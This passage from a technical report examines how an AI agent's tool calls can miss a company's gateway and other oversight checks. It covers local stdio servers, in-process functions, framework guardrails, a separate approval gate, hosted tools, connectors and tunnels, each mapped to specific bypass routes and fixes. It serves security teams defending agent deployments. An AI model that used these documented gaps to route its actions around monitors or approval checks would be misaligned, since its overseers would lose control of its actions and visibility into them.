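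The server loses access to the user's files, as it does when the gateway launches it. It also gains an address, so a client can connect to it without going through the gateway. The retailer's 60 ticket calls missed the gateway this way. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that servers on an internal network need authentication and that companies must consider lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others. This problem was smaller when the server used stdio and only its client could reach it.

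The move also has to include removing the old `files` entry, or the model can still call the local server.

#### The server runs in a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a process can do, for example by allowing it to open only one folder. The MCP project's security guidance recommends that clients run local servers with minimal default privileges and let users grant more, such as access to a particular directory. For the retailer, a sandbox would block the server from opening files outside `/srv/returns`, instead of relying on it to comply with a request.

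Sandboxing limits what the server can do after it receives a call, which the other remedies mostly leave open. It doesn't check the call. If the agent asks the server to delete every file in `/srv/returns` and the sandbox allows writing there, the server deletes them, and the gateway has no record of it. A sandbox without a wrapper limits the damage from unmediated calls, but the calls still bypass the gateway. The two work well together because the wrapper can block a deletion and the sandbox can stop a faulty server from opening the customer addresses.

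### Whether MCP interceptors would cover stdio

The MCP project is developing a standard form of check called an interceptor. The project's April 2026 *Interceptors Charter* describes two types. Validators inspect a message and pass or fail it, while mutators change its contents, for example to remove personal data. According to the charter, today's gateways and proxies mostly can't reuse each other's checks.

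The working group's code does cover stdio. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026) begins with an example that adds a tool-call validator to a server and runs that server over stdio. Degiorgio (2026) wrote in a code comment in *Implement Go interceptor chain* that the checks work on all transports. In this design, the check runs inside the server program after the server receives the message, so it makes no difference whether the message came through a pipe or over a network.

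But somebody then has to build the check into the server. Model Context Protocol's *gomiddleware* (2026) describes an optional component that developers install in the server's own code to run interceptors automatically on every matching request. A company can do this for the servers it writes, but a server that an employee downloads will have interceptors only if its author added them. If that server is malicious, the check would also be running inside the program it is supposed to restrain.

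The design could still let a central gateway decide on calls that never leave the machine. Degiorgio describes a chain that can call interceptors on several servers through the same interface, whether they are local or remote. The retailer's file server could therefore send the details of each call to an interceptor that the security team runs, and wait for the answer before opening the file.

That only works if the server refuses calls when it can't get an answer. Degiorgio's chain can either refuse the call ("fail-closed") or let it continue ("fail-open"). With fail-open, a laptop that loses its connection would go back to making unmediated calls. The group has also added an audit mode for testing rules, in which a mutator works out a change but doesn't apply it.

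The most useful item in the charter for servers that a company didn't write is a shared "sidecar", a separate process that would let companies deploy interceptors without modifying each server. In April the charter listed it as "Ideating", while the Go and C# implementations were in progress. To check a stdio server, a sidecar would presumably have to read the pipe as a wrapper does, and the client would have to start the sidecar. The charter doesn't cover the internal workings of clients, so the standard probably won't require them to start it.

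None of this is part of MCP yet. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) reported in July that the November 2025 proposal was still a draft, with no committed protocol version or timeline. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's index listed no interceptor proposal as accepted or final. For now, a company that has to cover its stdio servers needs one of the other remedies.

### A local process that only relays calls

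Suppose the retailer has a client that can only start local servers. To connect it to the ticket server, a developer writes a small program called `ticket-relay`. The client starts this program and exchanges messages with it over stdio. The program has no tools of its own. It sends each line it receives to the gateway as a web request and writes the gateway's reply to its standard output.

The gateway covers calls to `ticket-relay`, although a scan of the client's configuration would list it as a local stdio server and a strict reading of the second premise would count its calls as missed. Nothing happens to a ticket until the call has crossed the network and the gateway has approved it. If the gateway hides `delete_ticket`, the relay passes on the shortened list and the model never receives the tool. The premise requires a call to cross a network before it takes effect, and these calls do,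 even though their first step is a pipe.

This holds only as long as the relay has no other way to complete a call. If the developer keeps the agent working during outages by having the relay switch to the ticket server's own address, every call during an outage goes directly to the server. If the relay saves and reuses the results of earlier calls, the agent might read a ticket that the gateway would no longer let it read, which is the danger that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembering earlier decisions.

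The client's configuration is the same in all these versions, so the security team has to examine the relay's code and control who can change it. This should be manageable because a program that only forwards messages can be very short.

The team also needs to know which credential the relay uses. As a stdio server, the relay reads a credential from its environment and presumably presents it to the gateway. If every copy of the relay in the company uses the same credential, the gateway allows or blocks each call but can't identify the agent that made it.

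A relay can also gain tools that run locally. Suppose the developer adds `read_attachment`, which opens files from the local disk, to `ticket-relay`. If the agent makes 100 calls a day to `ticket-relay` and 10 of them use the new tool, the gateway decides on only the other 90. The 10 are ordinary stdio calls, even though they go to the same process through the same pipe. An inventory that lists `ticket-relay` as one covered server would wrongly count them as covered, so the retailer has to record where each tool runs.

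## Tools that run inside the agent's own program

The retailer's refund tool is an in-process tool, meaning a function in the agent's own program. Its 150 calls a day run inside that program, without using a network or a pipe. The third premise fails for these calls because they are never protocol messages.

### How a function becomes a tool

Most developers use an agent framework, a library that runs the loop between model and tools for them. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, putting `@function_tool` above a function turns it into a tool. The code below adapts an order-cancelling example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* to the retailer's refunds.

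```python
from agents import Agent, Runner, function_tool

@function_tool
def refund(order_id: int, amount: int) -> str:
    """Refund a lost order."""
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return f"Refunded {amount} dollars for order {order_id}."

agent = Agent(name="Support agent", tools=[refund])
result = await Runner.run(agent, "Order 123 never arrived.")
```

Here `payments` stands for the retailer's own payment code. When the model replies with a call to `refund`, the framework does roughly this:

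```python
tool = registered_tools[call.name]
output = tool(**json.loads(call.arguments))
```

It looks up the function by name and runs it with the model's arguments. The real code is longer, but it also runs in one process. No MCP client is involved, and no configuration file lists a server, so the inventories that find direct connections and stdio servers won't find this tool. Microsoft's Agent Framework works much the same way. The weather example in Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* puts `@tool` above a function and passes it to the agent.

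The tool's name and the amount cross the network once, inside the model's reply. A proxy between the agent and the model provider could read them there or remove the call, but a tool gateway isn't on that route. The reply also shows only that the model requested a refund. The function's output, which shows whether the refund happened, reaches the proxy in the agent's next request.

### The network request that the function makes later

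The refund function eventually contacts the payment company, but that connection is separate from the tool call. As with a local server that contacts an outside service, a firewall can record or block the connection but can't read the tool's name, the order number or the amount. If the same program also runs a nightly job that refunds cancelled orders, the firewall can't distinguish the job's connections from the agent's.

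A firewall rule can therefore allow or block the program's connection to the payment company, but it can't enforce "no refund above 200 dollars". It may also act too late. If `refund` marks the order as refunded before it contacts the payment company, blocking the connection leaves the order marked as refunded even though the customer hasn't received the money.

Other functions make no connection that a firewall could block. A function that changes a price in a local database only writes to the disk. Another might queue a refund for a different program to process overnight, so the connection comes from that program, hours after the agent's call.

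### In-process servers that use MCP

Calls to a function offered as an MCP tool don't necessarily pass through a gateway. In Claude Code, the application that starts a session can register MCP servers that run in-process, with the type `"sdk"`. Examples include the VS Code extension's own server and the connectors that Anthropic's desktop app delivers.

Before loading a server of any type other than `"sdk"`, Claude Code combines the applicable allowlists and denylists, then checks the server against the denylist and then the allowlist. According to Anthropic, `"sdk"` servers skip all three steps and load even when an administrator deploys an empty list of servers, which is the documented way to disable MCP. Anthropic states this exception clearly, but an administrator who knows only that their company has "disabled MCP" could easily miss it.

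The exemption is understandable, because the lists identify a server by its address, launch command or name, and an in-process server has only a name. Anthropic warns that a name is only a label and not a security control. The application that registers the server is also already running on the machine, so it could do the same work without presenting it as a tool.

In-process servers can lead a company to overcount its covered calls. If the retailer rebuilt its agent on Claude Code and offered `refund` through an in-process server, an inventory might list `refund` as an MCP tool. Someone could then reasonably assume that the gateway covers it, but all 150 calls would still miss the gateway.

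### The case for checking inside the framework

If a call never leaves the program, the simplest place to check it is inside the program. Agent frameworks let developers run their own code just before a tool runs, usually under the name of hooks, middleware or guardrails. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes a hook called `wrap_tool_call`, which runs around every tool call. The retailer could use it to limit refunds:

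```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refund_limit(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "refund" and call["args"]["amount"] > 200:
        return ToolMessage("Refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor.",
                           tool_call_id=call["id"])
    return handler(request)
```

The `handler` runs the tool. For a $500 refund, the wrapper sends the model a message instead of calling `handler`, so the refund isn't issued.

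A check in this position has the tool's name and arguments, which the firewall lacks. In Microsoft's framework, the equivalent check also receives the current session. If the session records who the customer is, a rule could block a refund on someone else's order. A gateway that receives only an order number and an amount would have to look up who the customer is.

The check can also track earlier calls. As written, `refund_limit` would allow two refunds of 150 dollars for the same order. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a checker that treats a permission as something a call uses up. In its example, an agent may email a report once. The checker marks that permission as used before the mail tool runs, so it refuses a second attempt even if the first one failed. The retailer could likewise allow one refund per order.

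Such rules depend on the hooks' order. In LangChain, the first wrapper in the list surrounds all the others, and LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first. Suppose the retailer lists a one-refund-per-order rule first and a wrapper that retries failed tools second. If the payment company pays but its reply gets lost, the retry wrapper runs `refund` again without going back through the rule, and the customer may receive two refunds when the rule approved only one. A rule that limits actual payments is probably better placed last, where it would run before every attempt.

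### Calls that the built-in checks skip

Each framework attaches its checks at a different point, so each misses different calls.

| Framework | Where the check attaches | Calls it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A function tool | Function tools with no guardrail attached, hosted tools, and the built-in computer, shell and patch tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | An agent or a single run | Later runs, if the developer attached the check to one run; in .NET, agents that don't use `FunctionInvokingChatClient` |
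| LangChain | An agent | Tools that the model provider runs |

The OpenAI entry combines the current guide with OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version of the SDK. The built-in shell tool is the most worrying omission because an agent can use a shell in place of many other tools.

LangChain's coverage has a gap because the developer's program doesn't run a function when the agent uses a hosted tool, so a wrapper around function calls can't catch that use. For the tools that Anthropic hosts, LangChain notes that there is "no execute callback needed".

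OpenAI's SDK also has input guardrails, which check the user's request rather than individual tool calls. By default, they run at the same time as the model to save time. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. For example, the agent might issue a refund before the guardrail blocks the customer's message. Developers can change one setting to make the guardrail finish first, but this makes the reply slower.

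Approval settings also depend on the developer. Microsoft's *tool approval* shows how to require a person's approval for individual functions by wrapping each one in a special type. Unwrapped functions run without approval. Some of Microsoft's Python samples turn approval off to keep the code short, with a comment that it should be required in production. A developer who copies the function without the comment gets a tool that runs without approval.

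Products built on these hooks have similar limits. Arcjet sells security checks for agents, and its adapters for OpenAI's SDK attach to function tools. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists what the adapters don't cover, including MCP tools, hosted tools, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools. A company could use a gateway for its MCP calls and an adapter like this for its functions, but it would then have to keep two sets of rules and two logs consistent. Its hosted and shell tools would still need another control.

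### A checker that shares a process with the tools

The main objection to all these checks is that they run in the same process as the code they are supposed to control. All code in a process shares the same memory, and in a language like Python almost any of it can change almost any other code there, so a faulty or malicious library could alter or remove the check. A check in shared memory therefore fails Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, which is that it be tamper proof.

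Code can also skip the check by accident. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `close_complaint`, which apologizes to the customer and then calls `payments.refund` itself. The framework checks the call to `close_complaint`, and `refund_limit` lets it through because the tool has a different name. A 500-dollar refund can then go out even though the framework checked every tool call, because it doesn't check the call to `payments.refund` inside the tool.

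OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." If the retailer puts the limit inside `payments.refund`, calls from both tools have to pass that check. The function then enforces the company's policy, so it must meet Anderson's requirements.

A more rigorous checker doesn't remove the objection either. The core of Agenra runs in Lean, a language that supports computer-checked proofs about programs, and it decides on each call before Python runs the tool. But Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the Python code that passes calls to the core. They acknowledge that their boundary relies on a feature of Python "which does not isolate arbitrary Python code", and that the monitor needs protection from modification. The proofs establish that the core applies its rules correctly to the calls it receives, but not that the surrounding program sends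 it every call.

Defenders of in-process checks can reply that the model produces text and isn't malicious code running in the process. The framework turns that text into calls to registered tools. If the model requests a refund of 5,000 dollars because it misread an order or a customer's message manipulated it, `refund_limit` refuses the request. Neither the model nor the customer can edit the check unless one of the tools runs code that the model writes.

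This is a good reply for an agent like the retailer's. An in-process check is enough against the model's mistakes and many deceptive requests that reach it as text. It is much weaker against a compromised library, and it doesn't help with a tool that a developer forgot to cover. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI tells developers in its guide to add independent limits on files, network access and identity alongside this check, and to refuse an action if its review times out.

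### A gate outside the framework

An in-process check can also fail when nobody has altered or forgotten it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that can pause for human approval, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found that some side effects occurred despite the pauses.

A side effect here is a change outside the program, such as a payment or an email. Khan traces the failures to the frameworks' schedulers, which determine what code runs when. A check in a framework's control flow depends on the same scheduler. Khan accepts that a framework could include a sound approval check. But a company would then need that repair in every framework it uses, and in all later versions.

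Khan's alternative is SoundGate, a small program that runs as a separate process. Before a tool causes a side effect, a wrapper around it asks SoundGate for permission and goes ahead only if the answer is "release". The wrapper is about 22 lines of Python. It submits an identifier for the agent's current run, a key that names the effect (such as `refund:123`) and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

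1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this key in this run, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected this key, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Suppose a supervisor approves the refund for order 123 and the framework later repeats the step, as some frameworks do when they resume after a pause. The wrapper submits the key `refund:123` again, SoundGate rejects it as a duplicate, and the customer gets one refund. But if the developer's code generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate treats the repeat as a new refund.

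The submission doesn't include the amount as something to check, so if the wrapper marks a 5,000-dollar refund as not needing approval, SoundGate releases it. The retailer would still need `refund_limit` or a similar rule to determine which refunds require a supervisor, whose answer SoundGate then makes binding.

The gate is small enough to analyze, which was Anderson's third requirement. Randomized tests showed that an early version could release a held effect if the wrapper submitted it again with the approval flag off. Khan fixed this, and later checks of a mathematical model of the gate found another bug. Two bugs in such a short list of rules suggest that the checks developers write into their own tools are worth testing too.

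### Making sure that every effect reaches the gate

Like any gateway, SoundGate can't stop an effect that nobody submits to it. Khan compares several ways to make tools submit their effects, and ranks those that the operating system's kernel enforces above those that depend on developers.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-enforced routes | The operating system blocks the tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate | Effects through shared files, shared memory or local messages between processes |
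| Wrapper at one call point | Developers route every tool through the wrapper at the place where the framework calls tools | Any tool that a developer forgets to route |
| Code checker | A program searches the source code for direct calls to a list of risky functions | Calls that the program chooses only as it runs, and calls inside other people's libraries |

The code checker supplements the wrapper. If `payments.refund` is on its list, the checker should flag the direct call in `close_complaint`. It wouldn't find the same call inside a library that the retailer downloaded. Khan recommends relying on the wrapper and the checker only where the operating system can't enforce the route. Extra kernel restrictions blocked all three channels that Khan tried that don't use the network: a file write, a local socket and shared memory.

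The methods also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool and no other control is in place, the tool works normally and nobody notices. If the kernel enforces the route, the tool's first connection fails with an error, and the developer has to find out why. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal by default for this reason.

Kernel-enforced routes are hard to apply to in-process tools. The kernel's rules apply to a whole process, and the refund function shares its process with the agent, which has to contact the model provider. The retailer would have to allow connections to the model provider as well, and the kernel couldn't identify which part of the program was making them. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests, which used scripted models and no outside services.

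Payments raise a similar problem. The wrapper issues the refund itself once SoundGate releases it, but it can't reach the payment company if its process can connect only to the gate. The retailer would need another program, outside the restricted process, to send the approved refunds.

### What the gate costs

Checking with SoundGate adds little delay. Khan measured a median of about 53 microseconds for a Python program to send SoundGate a permission request and get an answer on the same machine. Almost all of that time is communication, as the decision takes less than a microsecond. SoundGate can run inside the agent's process to save this time, but then the shared-process objection applies again.

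Khan also tried SoundGate on tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent completed 20 conversations with the gate and 20 without. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The typical conversation took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. The sample is small, and every change was approved immediately, so these times don't include how long a real supervisor would take to decide.

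A company that moves money will probably want the gate's decisions to survive a crash. SoundGate can save each decision to disk before responding, which raises the median delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Even at 11 milliseconds each, the retailer's 150 refunds would add less than two seconds of waiting a day.

The larger problems are operational. If the gate goes down, the wrapper has to fail closed and refuse every effect. Somebody also has to find every tool that causes a side effect, which Khan considers the real burden of integration. This might take an afternoon for an agent with six tools, but it would take far longer for a company whose teams have been adding functions for a year.

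### Moving the function behind the gateway

The retailer may be able to avoid adding a second gate by turning `refund` into an MCP server with its own address, registering the server with its existing gateway and pointing the agent at that gateway. The 150 calls would then cross the network as protocol messages, so the gateway could apply its rules to them and log them next to the ticket calls. The payment code would also run in a separate process, where a fault in one of the agent's libraries couldn't alter it directly.

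In exchange, the retailer has to run another server, and the function can no longer read the agent's session from memory. The server also has to reject calls that don't come from the gateway, or refund calls could bypass the gateway as the 60 direct ticket calls did. This seems worth the trouble for a tool that moves money. A function that only formats dates can stay in the agent's program, as long as someone has recorded that its calls don't go through the gateway.

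The retailer also has to remove the old payment code, and the key it uses, from the agent's program. If `refund` stays in the agent's list of tools, the model can still choose it, and those calls will miss the gateway. Removing `refund` from the list isn't enough, because `close_complaint` would still call `payments.refund`.

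## Tools and connectors that run in the model provider's cloud

The retailer's agent makes 140 calls a day that start outside the retailer's network. Ninety are web searches run on the model provider's computers. The other 50 go to a document service through a connector, a link that the provider maintains between its AI products and an outside service. The fourth premise fails for all 140 because the provider sends them from its own cloud, so they never reach the retailer's gateway.

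A tool's name doesn't show where it runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic defines its Bash and text-editing tools and trains its models to use them, but they are client tools, so the customer's program runs each command. Web search, web page retrieval and code execution are server tools, which this report calls hosted tools.

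OpenAI and Google also have hosted tools. Opper sells a gateway that sits between applications and models, not between agents and tools. Opper's *Provider server-side tools* lists OpenAI's `code_interpreter` and Google's `googleSearch` among the tools that a provider runs while it prepares a response. Opper forwards requests for these tools unchanged. Even if a company sent all its model traffic through such a gateway, the searches would still run on the provider's servers, outside the gateway.

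### Who starts the call and who can log it

Four arrangements break the fourth premise, and they leave records in different places.

| Arrangement | Who starts the call | Where the tool runs | Who can log the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tool | The provider | The provider's computers | The provider, and the customer's application from the response |
| Remote MCP server that the provider calls | The provider | The server operator's computers | The same two, and the server's operator |
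| Private MCP server behind a tunnel | The provider, over a connection that the customer opened | The customer's network | The same two, and the customer at the server |
| Agent on the customer's machines with cloud connectors | The provider, at the agent's request | The connected service | The provider, the service, and the agent's own session |

The retailer has the fewest options with a web search, because there is no server whose log it could request. With a remote MCP server, the retailer can replace the server's address with the gateway's.

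### One request with three tool calls inside it

Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late. The agent needs to know whether the courier has reported delays and what the retailer offers for late parcels, which is in a document that an outside service stores. The agent sends Anthropic one request, shortened here:

```json
{
  "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Why is my parcel late, and what can I claim?"}],
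  "mcp_servers": [{"type": "url", "name": "documents", "url": "ADDRESS OF THE DOCUMENT SERVER"}],
  "tools": [
    {"type": "web_search_20250305", "name": "web_search"},
    {"type": "mcp_toolset", "mcp_server_name": "documents"}
  ]
}
```

The next thing to arrive is normally the finished answer. In between, the following happens:

| Step | Event | Traffic on the retailer's network |
|---:|---|---|
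| 1 | The agent sends the request | One encrypted request to Anthropic |
| 2 | Anthropic asks the document server for its list of tools | None |
| 3 | The model requests a search for courier delays, and Anthropic runs it | None |
| 4 | The model calls the document server's `search` tool, and Anthropic sends the call | None |
| 5 | The model calls `fetch` to read the policy, and Anthropic sends the call | None |
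| 6 | Anthropic returns the answer | One encrypted response |

The gateway receives none of the three tool calls. The number of requests also does not reliably indicate the number of calls, because the model decides how many calls to make before it answers.

The provider's response does record these tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, it includes a `server_tool_use` block with the name and input of each hosted tool called, followed by a block with the result. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes a similar pair of blocks for each call to a remote server: an `mcp_tool_use` block with the server name, tool name and arguments, and a matching result block. OpenAI returns an `mcp_list_tools` item when it fetches a server's tools and an `mcp_call` item, with the arguments and output, for each call.

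The retailer's program can therefore log all of these calls if its developer saves the blocks, but this step is easy to forget. OpenAI's introductory example prints only the text of the answer, so a developer who builds on it would have a working agent with no record of its hosted calls.

The record normally arrives after the call has run, but Anthropic documents an exception. If the model calls a hosted tool and one of the application's own functions at the same time, Anthropic returns both calls, waits for the function's result and runs the hosted tool only at the start of the next request. The application could inspect the waiting call and refuse to continue. But this happens only when the model makes both kinds of call together, so a company can't use it as a checkpoint.

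### Anthropic's connectors and the desktop app

Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that connector calls come from Anthropic's cloud in every Claude client, including the desktop and mobile apps. When someone uses the desktop app on a company laptop, the laptop sends the conversation to Anthropic, and Anthropic, not the laptop, contacts the service.

A connector therefore can't reach a server on a private network, even if the user can open that server from the same laptop. The server has to accept connections from Anthropic's IP addresses on the standard HTTPS port. If a connector works even though the company's firewall blocks the service, the call probably comes from Anthropic's cloud.

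The desktop app can also use local MCP servers listed in its configuration file, which connect through the laptop's network. Two tools in the same conversation can therefore take different routes, so the company needs separate controls for them.

On Team plans, only an organization's owners can add a custom connector. On Enterprise plans, people with a suitable custom role can too. Each member then signs in to the connector individually. On individual plans, users add their own connectors, so an employee who uses a personal Claude account for work is outside the company's controls. A corporate account doesn't fully solve this, because Anthropic lets people sign in to a connector with personal credentials while using Claude through their employer. The retailer's approved document connector could then connect to an employee's private files.

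Anthropic also provides some connectors that administrators don't have to add. Its Claude Docs connector, for example, appears in Claude Code with no setup on accounts where it is available. An inventory of the connectors that administrators added would miss it.

Claude's Research feature, which runs long investigations across many sources, can call connector tools without asking for further approval. Anthropic advises users to disable tools that can change data before using Research. The retailer might let Research read its policy documents, but the same connector may also offer a tool that deletes them.

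### Three routes into Claude Code

Connectors that a user adds at claude.ai also appear in Claude Code. They reach it by different routes depending on the kind of session, and Anthropic documents separate controls for each route.

| Session | How connectors arrive | What governs them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code fetches connectors itself, for example in a terminal | Claude Code gets the list from claude.ai | Claude Code's settings and the organization's controls on each tool |
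| Cloud session | The session's host delivers them through a proxy | Server allowlists and denylists that reach the session, and the organization's controls on each tool |
| Local or SSH session in the desktop app | The app registers them as in-process servers | The organization's controls at claude.ai, but none of Claude Code's MCP settings |

Despite its name, the `disableClaudeAiConnectors` setting affects only connectors that Claude Code itself fetches. If the retailer turns it on, a developer loses the document connector in the terminal but still has it when they open the same project in the desktop app, because of the exemption for in-process servers described earlier.

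In cloud sessions, the proxy changes each connector's address, so a rule that identifies the document server by its original address doesn't match. If the rule is on an allowlist, the connector stops working and someone reports the problem. If it is on a denylist, the connector presumably keeps working, and the administrator may believe it is blocked.

The organization's controls apply to individual tools, so they are closer to a gateway's rules. An administrator can set a tool to "blocked" or "ask". Claude never receives a blocked tool, in chat or in any of these sessions. If a tool is set to "ask", Claude Code prompts the user on every call, even in modes that normally skip prompts. In a mode that can't prompt, it denies the call.

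But the "ask" setting doesn't apply to Claude Code in the desktop app's local and SSH sessions, which use the session's ordinary permission rules instead. If the retailer sets the connector's `delete_document` tool to "ask", a developer has to approve each deletion in a terminal, but a permission rule may allow deletions automatically in those desktop sessions. For a tool that can do serious damage, "blocked" is safer, although it also removes the tool from chat.

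A connector can also duplicate a server that the company has put behind its gateway. Claude Code detects duplicates by comparing addresses, as it does with plugins' servers. The gateway's entry for a ticket system and the ticket connector have different addresses, so a user who has both keeps both. The gateway allows or blocks only the calls made through its own entry, while Anthropic's cloud sends the connector's calls.

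### Running the agent on the company's own machines

A company might try to restore the fourth premise by running the agent itself. This moves some calls into its network, but often fewer than the word "self-hosted" suggests.

Anthropic offers self-hosted environments for Claude Code's cloud sessions. A customer runs a program called a runner inside its own network. The runner checks Anthropic's queue for work, copies the code repository and starts Claude Code on the customer's machine. Shell commands run on that machine, and files and build products stay there. Prompts, responses and tool results still go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript.

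If an organization has connector delivery turned on, Anthropic still delivers its claude.ai connectors to self-hosted sessions through `api.anthropic.com`, which the runner also needs to get work. A firewall that filters only by address therefore can't block the connectors and leave the rest working. It can't block a hosted search at all, because the search starts in Anthropic's cloud. To remove the connectors, an administrator can instead place a fixed list of MCP servers on the runner's machine, which makes Claude Code drop the delivered ones.

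Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has a similar division. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, in which the agent's tools run on infrastructure the customer controls while Anthropic runs the agent's loop. The customer can also rent a sandbox, such as the one described in Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, which has its own control over outgoing traffic. Such a control can stop a shell command from contacting an unknown site, but it doesn't apply to an MCP call that Anthropic sends from its own cloud.

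OpenAI's equivalent, the Agents API, has a setting called `connection_origin` that determines where calls to an HTTP server start. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the calls start in the session's environment if the value is `environment`, and OpenAI makes the connection if the setting is omitted. The main example in OpenAI's *Agents API* has a self-hosted environment, a hosted web search and an MCP server with no `connection_origin`. Both the searches and the MCP calls therefore start at OpenAI, although the word `self_hosted` could suggest that all the agent's calls start on the company's machines.

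Changing the value to `environment` helps only if the company hosts the environment, since OpenAI can also host it. The company can then give the agent the gateway's address and handle its calls like those of any other internal client. For Claude, a more complete option is the version listed in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* in which the customer runs the whole service. That should bring the agent's loop into the customer's network, but the customer would still need to check where each tool runs.

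### How an MCP tunnel works

Many useful MCP servers are on private networks that a provider can't reach. Anthropic introduced tunnels in May 2026 to connect to these servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* (2026). The tunnels are in research preview, and customers have to request access.

Suppose the retailer wants people to use its ticket server from Claude without putting the server on the internet. Anthropic describes two programs that the retailer would run inside its network. One is `cloudflared`, a connector made by the network company Cloudflare, and the other is a proxy made by Anthropic. A call then travels like this:

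1. `cloudflared` opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare's network and keeps it open.
2. An owner of the retailer's Claude organization adds the ticket server as a connector, using a name under the tunnel's own domain.
3. An employee asks Claude to update a ticket, and Claude sends an MCP request to that name.
4. The request travels through the open connection to `cloudflared`, which passes it to the proxy.
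5. The proxy decrypts the request and uses the name to find the ticket server's private address.
6. The proxy checks that the address is in an allowed range and forwards the request. The reply returns by the same route.

The retailer doesn't have to allow any incoming connections, because its own program opened the connection. Cloudflare carries the messages but can't read them, since only the retailer has the key that decrypts them. Cloudflare can still see when the retailer uses the tunnel and how much data passes through. Only Claude can connect to the names under the tunnel's domain, and Anthropic takes responsibility for sending requests only to tunnels that belong to the customer's organization.

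These are good protections against outsiders, but none of them checks whether the tool call itself should be allowed. If the model requests `delete_ticket`, the proxy forwards the request because it comes from the right organization, goes to an approved server and is encrypted. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* states that the tunnel doesn't authenticate to the server either, and that customers have to configure sign-in on each server themselves. Sign-in can establish which employee is asking and what that employee may do, but it doesn't apply the gateway's rule against deletions by agents.

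Anthropic's announcement calls the software that customers install "a lightweight gateway", which could mislead someone counting covered calls. In this report's terms it is a relay, because it chooses a destination and doesn't evaluate the call. It decrypts each request, so a check would be possible there, but the documented checks cover only the name and the address.

A tunnel can widen the gap. Before the retailer sets one up, only clients that can reach the private network can call the ticket server. Afterwards, Claude can also call it from Anthropic's cloud, and those calls miss the gateway if the route leads straight to the ticket server.

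The fix is to point the tunnel's route at the gateway. The proxy then forwards the employee's request to the gateway, which blocks the deletion or passes a permitted call to the ticket server. By default the proxy connects only to private addresses, so an internal gateway that accepts Streamable HTTP should work without being exposed to the internet.

### OpenAI's tunnel

OpenAI has a tunnel for the same purpose, with a different design. According to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, the customer runs a program called `tunnel-client`, which repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests, forwards them to the private server and sends back the replies. ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and applications that use OpenAI's API can send requests through the tunnel.

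| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the middle | Cloudflare's | OpenAI's own |
| How requests arrive | Over a connection that stays open | When the client asks for them |
| Servers it can reach | Streamable HTTP | HTTP or stdio |
| What limits the destination | Configured routes and address ranges | The configured server |

Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, explains that OpenAI chose this design because a third-party tunnel adds another vendor to review and trust, while a virtual private network opens a much broader connection than one MCP server needs. Kurylenko calls the result "a narrow path to configured private tools". The path is narrow because OpenAI can reach only the servers that the customer has configured, but it doesn't limit which of those servers' tools OpenAI's products may call.

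Because `tunnel-client` supports stdio, ChatGPT could read the returns folder if the client ran on the same machine as the retailer's file server. The call would start in OpenAI's cloud and end in a pipe, which would break both the second and fourth premises. Pointing the client at the gateway solves this only if the gateway can also reach the file server, as in the arrangements discussed for local servers.

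One feature of OpenAI's `tunnel-client` does check individual requests. Harpoon, a small MCP server inside the client, lets OpenAI's products call ordinary web interfaces on a private network. The customer labels each target and lists the permitted methods, and callers can't choose any other address. The retailer could allow requests that read from its payment system and refuse those that write to it. Harpoon's documented limits cover only targets, methods, sizes and times, so the retailer would still have to enforce a rule such as "no refund above 200 dollars" somewhere else.

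### Controls that can stop a call

The most complete way to control calls to remote MCP servers is to give the provider the gateway's address instead of the server's. The provider still starts each call, but the gateway can allow or block it before it reaches the server. For the retailer, this would cover the 50 document calls if the gateway can connect to the document service. The retailer also has to remove the old connector, or Claude will still have a connection that bypasses the gateway.

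The provider's cloud then has to be able to reach the gateway, through a tunnel or over the public internet. If the gateway is on the public internet, the retailer could accept connections only from Anthropic's addresses. But Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Tag, which lets people use Claude in Slack, that its services share these addresses and that customers can't get dedicated ones. The rule therefore admits traffic from Anthropic as a whole, not only from the retailer's agents.

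Anthropic doesn't forward users' identities or network addresses to MCP servers, so the gateway can tell users apart only if they sign in individually. If employees share one key, the gateway can't apply different rules to different people.

Developers who write their own agents can also make the tool calls from their own program instead of the provider's cloud. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* contrasts hosted MCP tools with servers that the developer's program connects to. With the latter, "Your runtime owns the connection, approvals, and network boundaries". The program is then an ordinary MCP client, and the developer can point it at the gateway.

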